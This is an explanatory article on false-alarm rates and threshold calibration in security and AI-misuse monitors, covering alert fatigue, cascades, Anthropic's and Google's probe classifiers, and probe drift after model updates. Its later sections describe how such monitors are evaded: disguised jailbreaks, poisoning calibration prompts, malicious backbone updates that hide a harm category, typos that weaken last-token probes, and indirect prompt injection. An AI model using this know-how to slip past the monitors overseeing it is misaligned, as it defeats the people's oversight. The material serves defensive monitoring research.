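Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, 66% of alarms are real. With one per 1,000, the share falls to 2%. If the monitor groups the records into events of ten, the second rate produces about 100 false alarms a day. One person might have time to check them all, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would still care about the alarms at that rate.

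The base rate also makes the absence of an alarm look more informative than it is. In the million-event example, over 99.99% of the events that raise no alarm are benign, but this would also be true if the monitor never raised an alarm.

Evasion makes these problems worse. In the earlier Gaussian example with a 0.01% limit, lowering the threshold to catch disguised attacks multiplied false alarms by 33. Here that would mean about 3,300 false alarms a day instead of 100.

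### What each false alarm costs

Most obviously, false alarms take up the time of the people who check them, usually analysts in a security operations centre. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper from the security training institute SANS, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would occupy nearly 94 analysts if each alert took ten minutes. By the same arithmetic, the monitor in the first table would need about 81 analysts at a false-alarm rate of 0.38% and 12 at 0.05%. In practice, organisations leave alerts unread rather than hire 81 analysts, and the same paper reports that nearly half of all alerts are not investigated. A vendor sponsored the paper, which argues for AI-assisted centres, so its figures may overstate the problem.

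In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine security staff faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 an automatic system handled some of them. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. A benign trigger isn't an error by the tool, but it still takes up an analyst's time. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed analysts about such alarms in *99% False Positives*.

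The 0.01% figure still overstates the number of attacks, because one attack can set off many alerts. A single break-in in 2021 set off more than 1,000. Despite the many alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period raised no network alert that could have revealed them.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) reports about 30 million alerts over 390 days from two customers of a commercial security operations centre, who had 42 incidents between them. That is roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. Analysts saw fewer alerts than this, because the total includes alerts from rules the centre had already switched off for being too noisy. The incident total includes only attacks in which at least one step succeeded. A small minority of rules caused most of the alerts, which suggests that fixing a few rules could remove much of the noise.

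Other organisations have far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports a median of about 100 a day. Some of the difference probably depends on whether alerts are counted before or after filtering. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a centre where filtering reduces thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds. Most of these figures come from tools with hand-written rules, so they are better evidence of how many alarms people can handle than of how many a learned monitor would raise.

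People also learn to ignore alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories, which suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If the same is true of security staff, they would lose faith in every monitor in the first table. Yang and colleagues give the example of the data breach at the retailer Target, where the security team did not act on alerts that tools had raised before the attack.

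False alarms also do less visible harm when someone silences them by adding an exclusion, which tells a rule not to raise an alarm in certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that depended on a file's path. A false alarm can therefore lead to a gap in detection that stays open for years, although each exclusion may have been sensible when added.

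When a monitor acts without waiting for a person, its false alarms directly affect legitimate users. The supercomputing centre's automatic system blocks internet addresses, and researchers connect from all over the world, so a wrong block can cut a researcher off from their work. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. The share with fully automated responses fell from 16% to 13%, which Lemon thinks likely reflects caution about false positives and disruption to the business. The survey had only about 300 respondents, so the three-point drop could also be chance.

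Chatbots that refuse suspicious requests have the same problem on a larger scale. Their false alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as chemists and security engineers. If false alarms were spread evenly, someone who sent 50 harmless requests a day would have a 17% chance of at least one wrongful refusal each day at a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, and a 2.5% chance at 0.05%.

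### Ranking alerts

An operator with a fixed number of analysts can rank alerts instead of choosing a threshold in advance. The analysts start with the most suspicious alert and stop when they run out of time. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight sets of alerts, including one from a company where a single tool had raised 15,060 alerts in a week. They scored each alert by its severity and by simple patterns, such as how rare it was and how many different rules had fired on the same machine. This ranking had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

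This ranking method needs no training data and almost no computation. But an AUC covers the whole ranking, while analysts see only the top of it, and most of the datasets came from test networks. Ranking also works only when the decision can wait, whereas a chatbot has to decide whether to refuse while the user is still there.

### Cascades

A cascade runs two monitors in sequence. The first uses little compute and scores every event, with a threshold low enough to escalate anything slightly suspicious. The second is stronger but uses more compute, so it checks only the escalated events and raises any alarms. Because most benign events never reach the second stage, the operator can use a much better detector there than they could run on every event.

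Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of benign events that the first stage escalates, and $\alpha_{2|1}$ the share of those escalated events on which the second stage raises an alarm. Let $d_1$ and $d_{2|1}$ be the corresponding shares for attacks. Then the whole system has

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \alpha_1\,\alpha_{2|1}, \qquad \text{detection rate} = d_1\,d_{2|1}$$

Suppose the first stage escalates 5% of benign events and 98% of attacks, and the second raises alarms on 1% of the benign events it receives and 95% of the attacks:

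| | Benign events | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the first stage | 999,900 | 100 |
| Escalated to the second stage | about 50,000 | 98 |
| Alarms | about 500 | 93 |

The system has a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 93%. The second stage also has an easier base rate, since about one in 500 of the events it receives is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 originally.

The rate $\alpha_{2|1}$ applies to escalated events, which are the hard ones, so testing the second stage on ordinary traffic doesn't measure it. Suppose the first stage escalates 5% of benign events, and the second stage would wrongly flag 1% of all benign events if it ran alone. If the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade's false-alarm rate is 0.05%. If all of the second stage's errors fall on events that the first stage escalates, the rate is still 1%. A second stage that uses different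 evidence from the first is therefore more useful than one that is merely larger.

In a two-stage monitor, an attack that the first stage does not escalate never reaches the second. If attackers find a disguise that lowers the first stage's detection rate from 98% to 60%, the whole system can detect at most 60% of attacks, however good the second stage is. The remedy is to set the first stage's threshold low enough to leave a margin. This mainly requires more computation, since the second stage can filter out most of the extra events. With a single monitor, every extra benign event flagged at a lower threshold would be a false alarm.

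An operator can use a language model as the second stage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a 2026 paper on such systems, measures both the share of alerts sent on to an analyst and the share of attacks dismissed, because a system that dismissed every alert would create no work for analysts but miss every attack.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed it. The cascade has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, without refusing too many ordinary requests.

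Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Its developers report that it refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. They set the thresholds of both designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The exchange classifier was harder to defeat but required 50% more computation.

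The next system was a two-stage cascade. The first stage was a smaller language model that used about a third as much compute as the second. Its threshold was low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. On its own, the second stage would have flagged 0.1% of WildChat at its chosen threshold, so the cascade could flag at most 0.1%. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. The small model accounted for 77% of the total compute because it ran on all traffic.

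The production version therefore uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations the guarded model already produces, so it doesn't require a separate language model. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

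A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, because one high score anywhere is enough. They reduced this risk in two ways:

- During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 others score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single spike doesn't trigger an alarm.
- They gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe considered most harmful. With $\bar{z}_t$ for the averaged score at token $t$, the weight is proportional to $e^{\bar{z}_t}$. Confident false alarms in harmless conversations therefore incur a heavy penalty, while the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful has little influence.

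The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score combines both stages:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the small classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Together, the probe and the small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, although all of them flagged the same share of WildChat.

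Paid testers then tried to break each system. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
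| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the first cascade.

The size of the drop in false alarms depends on which figure is used for the earlier system. The paper compares the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the earlier system, nearly an eightfold reduction. But in the researchers' own implementation, the earlier design flagged only 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two intermediate systems flagged even less than the production system.

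The discovery rates are less certain because they rest on few discoveries. If the production system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would still yield at most one vulnerability about half the time. The evidence is stronger that the three newer systems as a group did better than the earlier design, with 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. But the rounds also differed in other ways, including the questions and the rewards.

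No paid tester found a method that got all eight answers from the two-stage cascade at that level of detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers found none for the production system in about 1,700 hours, which is encouraging, but experts might still find one.

### A flag rate is not a false-alarm rate

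The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all traffic on which the monitor raised an alarm. It comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Some of the flagged requests may really have been harmful. If a share $\pi$ of traffic is harmful, then

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is close to an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million requests. If 100 of the flagged requests are harmful, the false-alarm rate is about 0.04%, and if 400 are, it is about 0.01%. Someone has to review a sample of the flagged requests to estimate the false-alarm rate. The flag rate also gives almost no information about missed attacks, since it would fall to zero if the monitor stopped working.

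Labelled benign examples show which alarms are false, but a false-alarm rate measured on them applies only to that kind of example. The exchange classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat and 0.038% of production traffic with the same threshold. A rate can also drift as traffic changes.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report error rates on labelled test sets. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error that counted the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the miss rate. This rule is less strict than a fixed false-alarm limit. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weighting would treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

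The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, plain requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, disguised by an automated tester | 42.5% | 20.7% |

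The probe does nearly as well as the language model on plain requests at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would still mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. This rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because 0.7% is an error rate on selected examples and 0.05% is the share of live traffic flagged. The two figures also cover different subjects. Requests to attack a computer system look much like requests to defend one, so both monitors raise many false alarms on harmless security questions.

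Their cascade has two thresholds. It lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower one, raises an alarm if the score is above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. In one version, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The best cascades sent less than 10% of requests to the language model, and sending more eventually made the results worse. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, though. The upper threshold saves computation on obvious attacks, but the language model never checks the probe's most confident false alarms. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, every alarm has passed through both stages.

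Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The last row of the table is consistent with this, because a cascade can't recover disguised attacks that the probe scores very low.

A newer probe for cyber misuse detects more but has a much higher false-alarm rate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation examples. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. If the rate were 5% on all traffic, the million-event monitor would raise 50,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real. But the researchers chose benign examples that were hard to tell from attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. An operator would have to measure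 that rate before letting the probe block anyone.

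## Why a calibrated threshold stops holding

Operators set most monitors' thresholds from a sample of benign events, as Alfano and colleagues did. The operator scores benign events that the monitor didn't train on, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold where the allowed share of them would raise an alarm. With 1,000 benign events and a 1% false-alarm limit, that is the tenth-highest score. This procedure, called quantile calibration, needs no attack examples, so operators can repeat it whenever they like. But the threshold depends on which events were in the sample, and it keeps false alarms near the limit only while benign events keep getting similar scores.

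### How far off the threshold can be

Another 1,000 events from the same source would have a different tenth-highest score. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting when an image service has secretly swapped its generator, gives the exact spread. If the benign scores are independent and have no ties, and the threshold is the $r$-th highest of $m$ scores, the true false-alarm rate $p$ follows a beta distribution:

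$$p \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; m+1-r)$$

The $m$ scores divide the benign distribution into $m+1$ gaps, each with the same expected probability, and $r$ of these gaps lie above the threshold. With $r = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the average rate is $10/1001$, almost exactly 1%. But the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.48% to 1.70%. On a monitor that scores a million events a day, that is anywhere from 4,800 to 17,000 false alarms. The same calculation for other cases gives:

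| False-alarm limit | Benign events | Threshold | True false-alarm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.48% to 1.70% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | highest score | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 64,000 | 64th-highest score | 0.08% to 0.13% |

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the sample size. To get within a relative error $h$ of a target rate $p$, an operator needs about

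$$n \approx \frac{4}{h^2 p}$$

benign events. Getting within a quarter of the target takes 6,400 events at 1%, 64,000 at 0.1% and 640,000 at 0.01%.

Berlin also calibrated a card-fraud detector on 59,706 legitimate payments and checked it on 139,315 others. At a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, 13 of the new payments raised alarms, a rate of 0.0093%, but so few alarms are consistent with any true rate from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. Thresholds set on smaller samples miss their targets by more. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave between 2.4% and 8.6% across 20 random splits of the data.

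### Good ranking, unstable threshold

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't help if the scores themselves change later. Take the earlier Gaussian monitor, with its threshold at 2.33 for a 1% limit, and suppose that something moves every score, benign and malicious alike, by the same amount:

| Change in every score | AUC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |
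| Up by 1 | 0.998 | 9.2% | 99.6% |
| Down by 1 | 0.998 | 0.04% | 75% |

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift that they all share doesn't change it. An operator who checks the monitor by its AUC would see nothing wrong in any row.

Even without such a shift, the detection rate can vary widely while AUC stays nearly constant. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested a factory-inspection detector on three random data splits. Its AUC averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006, while its detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The test included only 33 defects, and each split also changed the training images, so the threshold is not the only cause of this variation.

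### Updating the model under a probe

Probes are especially vulnerable to shifting scores because a developer may at any time replace the language model whose activations they read. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of keeping the old probe and threshold after such an update.

The researchers trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. Then they swapped in the updated model and changed nothing else. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, trying two of the updates on two datasets. They set each threshold using either 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts, and redrew those prompts 1,000 times per test to average out sampling variation.

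The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, and detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. The one large fall came between two releases of Mistral's chat model, where false alarms nearly vanished and detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. A drop like this is more dangerous than a rise, because an operator may take fewer alarms for good news. AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests.

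It is less clear how often this would happen to a real operator. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group of nine tests, where most of the updates turned a base model into a chat model and the probe read prompts without the usual chat formatting. Few operators would make that switch with a monitor already in use. Nearly all of the other nine tests started from a chat or instruction-tuned model, and the false-alarm rate doubled or halved in three of them. These changes were also less common with a looser limit, occurring in six of the 18 tests at 5% compared with 11 at 1%.

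Most of the change came from two numbers, the average and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Shire and Kim turned this into a check that needs only stored benign prompts. With threshold $T$, average $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, the estimated change in false alarms is

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

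where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 and an update moves the average from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The estimated false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The check gives a warning when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of test and model layer, it caught 92% of the cases where the rate had really doubled or halved, and gave a needless warning in 10% of the rest. A rule based on the AUC caught 2%.

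### What recalibration costs

Resetting the threshold takes little work. The operator runs 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and uses the tenth-highest score as the new threshold, which requires no new labels. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, but it doesn't restore detection. After the large Mistral update, the recalibrated probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. The jump to 79.1% before recalibration had come entirely from the extra alarms.

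Recalibration also makes the threshold vulnerable to poisoning, since someone might tamper with the data used to set it. When ten of the 1,000 stored prompts were harmful prompts with high scores, the recalibrated probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% false-alarm limit allows ten alarms in the sample, and the planted prompts accounted for all ten, so the threshold was set above every benign score.

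Calibrating on live traffic avoids the need to store prompts, but it goes wrong whenever the share of attacks changes. Shire and Kim tried setting the threshold so that the same share of traffic scored above it before and after the update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, detection fell to between 20% and 32%, because the method treated the extra attacks as a shift in ordinary scores. The stored prompts are therefore the better choice, as long as attackers can't add to or change them and they still resemble the monitor's traffic.

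An attacker who controls the update is harder to stop. In three of five attempts, Shire and Kim produced an update that hid one category of harmful prompts from the probe without setting off either check. Testing with a small, secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed all three updates. However, Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to get around it.

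### Typos that recalibration can't fix

Recalibration works when the scores keep their order, but ordinary typing errors can change it. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found this in *Latent Undertow* with a probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probe on clean text from 29 datasets, then added about three common errors, such as a neighbouring key, a stray capital or a missing full stop, to each test message.

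With the threshold reset to give a 1% false-alarm rate on the altered messages, detection was 85.4%, compared with 97.4% on clean ones. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Because the threshold had already been reset, the 12-point drop shows that the monitor separates the two classes less well at low false-alarm rates.

The threshold stopped holding because this probe read only the last token of the message. A typo strongly changes the model's activations at the affected token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Typos near the end of the message therefore affected the probe at full strength. A small neural network reading the same token was affected just as much.

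Training on perturbed inputs recovered most of the loss. Detection then ranged from 93.8% to 98.0% for individual kinds of slip and was 93.8% for the full combination, with no loss on clean text. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and reading the activations at its end was simpler and worked better. Detection with typos was then 98.7%, and this method doesn't require guessing which slips users will make.

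Unfamiliar datasets were a bigger problem than typos. When David and colleagues tested the probe on datasets it had not trained on, it detected an average of 38.9% of unaltered attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, across the seven datasets that contained both classes. The added text raised this average only to 47.2%.

### A threshold from the wrong application

An operator may also calibrate the threshold on one kind of benign event and then deploy the monitor where other kinds occur. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied this for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads. They built probes for six open models working in four simulated applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking.

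Developers usually train such probes to separate the moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Those moments also differ in timing and length, and a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths could separate them with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath therefore tested the probes on the same moments of the same tasks without the injection. At the default threshold of 0.5, a typical probe flagged 80% of these clean moments.

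They then added clean counterparts to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like injections, and false alarms on clean counterparts fell to 17%. They had also changed the probe's classifier, but the new classifier still flagged 59% when trained on the old data, so the added examples account for the drop from 59% to 17%. A 17% false-alarm rate is still far too high for a monitor that acts alone, though it was measured at an arbitrary threshold of 0.5 that nobody had fitted to benign traffic.

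For applications the monitors had never seen, they compared two thresholds. One flagged 1% of normal content in the training applications, and the other flagged 1% in the new application itself. The table gives the median share of successful attacks, the ones that fooled the agent, that each monitor caught:

| Monitor | Threshold from training applications | Threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|
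| Standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with matched examples | 82% | 74% |
| Text filter with matched examples | 38% | 87% |

The 82% in the second row came with extra false alarms. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of normal content, but in the new applications it flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the model. The text filter, which reads the words instead of the activations, produced lower scores in the new applications, so the old threshold missed most attacks.

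The standard probe flagged 80% of clean counterparts at the default threshold, but it beat the probe with matched examples when the threshold was set using the new application. A strict threshold is higher than the scores of most of those clean counterparts, so the standard probe no longer flags them. Because the better monitor depends on the threshold, operators should compare monitors at the threshold they will use, calibrated on their own traffic.

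### Near-perfect scores that did not survive rewording

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made such a comparison in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, for monitors that read activations to detect harmful requests. Every monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of prompt. The researchers then collected 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak-style wrapping, and the harmless ones used alarming words or the same wrapping.

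The AUC of Latent Guard, a published monitor, fell to between 0.54 and 0.71 across 15 models. A simple word-count classifier did better, at 0.75.

Mishra and colleagues used each model's own refusals as a baseline for detection. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. With its threshold set to flag the same number of harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful ones. The same method caught 44% when applied to activations just before the model's reply, but there it mostly measured how inclined the model already was to refuse, which makes it a poor independent check on the model.

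These thresholds rest on about 24 flagged prompts out of 536. By the beta calculation, a sample of that size narrows the true false-alarm rate only to between roughly 3% and 6%. The kind of harmless prompt used for calibration mattered much more than the number. When the researchers set the threshold using only the prompts with alarming words, one probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping, while the models themselves had refused 4% of those prompts.

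### What happens to a worst-case bound

Any bound on what an attacker can do without raising an alarm holds only for a particular threshold. If benign events change and the operator recalibrates the threshold, the old bound no longer applies.

In the earlier tank example, suppose a worn pump makes the ordinary residuals larger, and the operator has to raise CUSUM's allowance from 2 mm to 3 mm per step to keep false alarms within the limit. The largest undetected gap after 100 steps rises from 210 mm to 310 mm. The tank overflows when the gap reaches 300 mm, so an undetected attack can now cause an overflow within 100 steps, although the attacker has gained no new ability.

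If the operator leaves the settings alone, the 210 mm bound still holds but the false-alarm limit doesn't, so the guarantee no longer provides both at once, which is what made it useful.

Certificates also go out of date when the threshold or the model changes. In the earlier Lipschitz example, where an attack scores 0.93, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the safe radius from 0.165 to 0.115. If the update replaces the model that produces the scores, the 0.93 no longer applies either, and the defender has to recompute the certificate from the start. Detection rates under attack also have to be measured again after an update.

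Berlin's calibration method recalculates the scale for each new version of a detector, so that a calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% false-alarm rate. This is convenient for users, but it can hide a change in robustness, because the calibrated threshold stays at 0.5 even when the corresponding raw score changes. A defender who relies on a worst-case bound should also record the raw threshold, and compute the bound in advance for the range of raw thresholds that recalibration is likely to produce.
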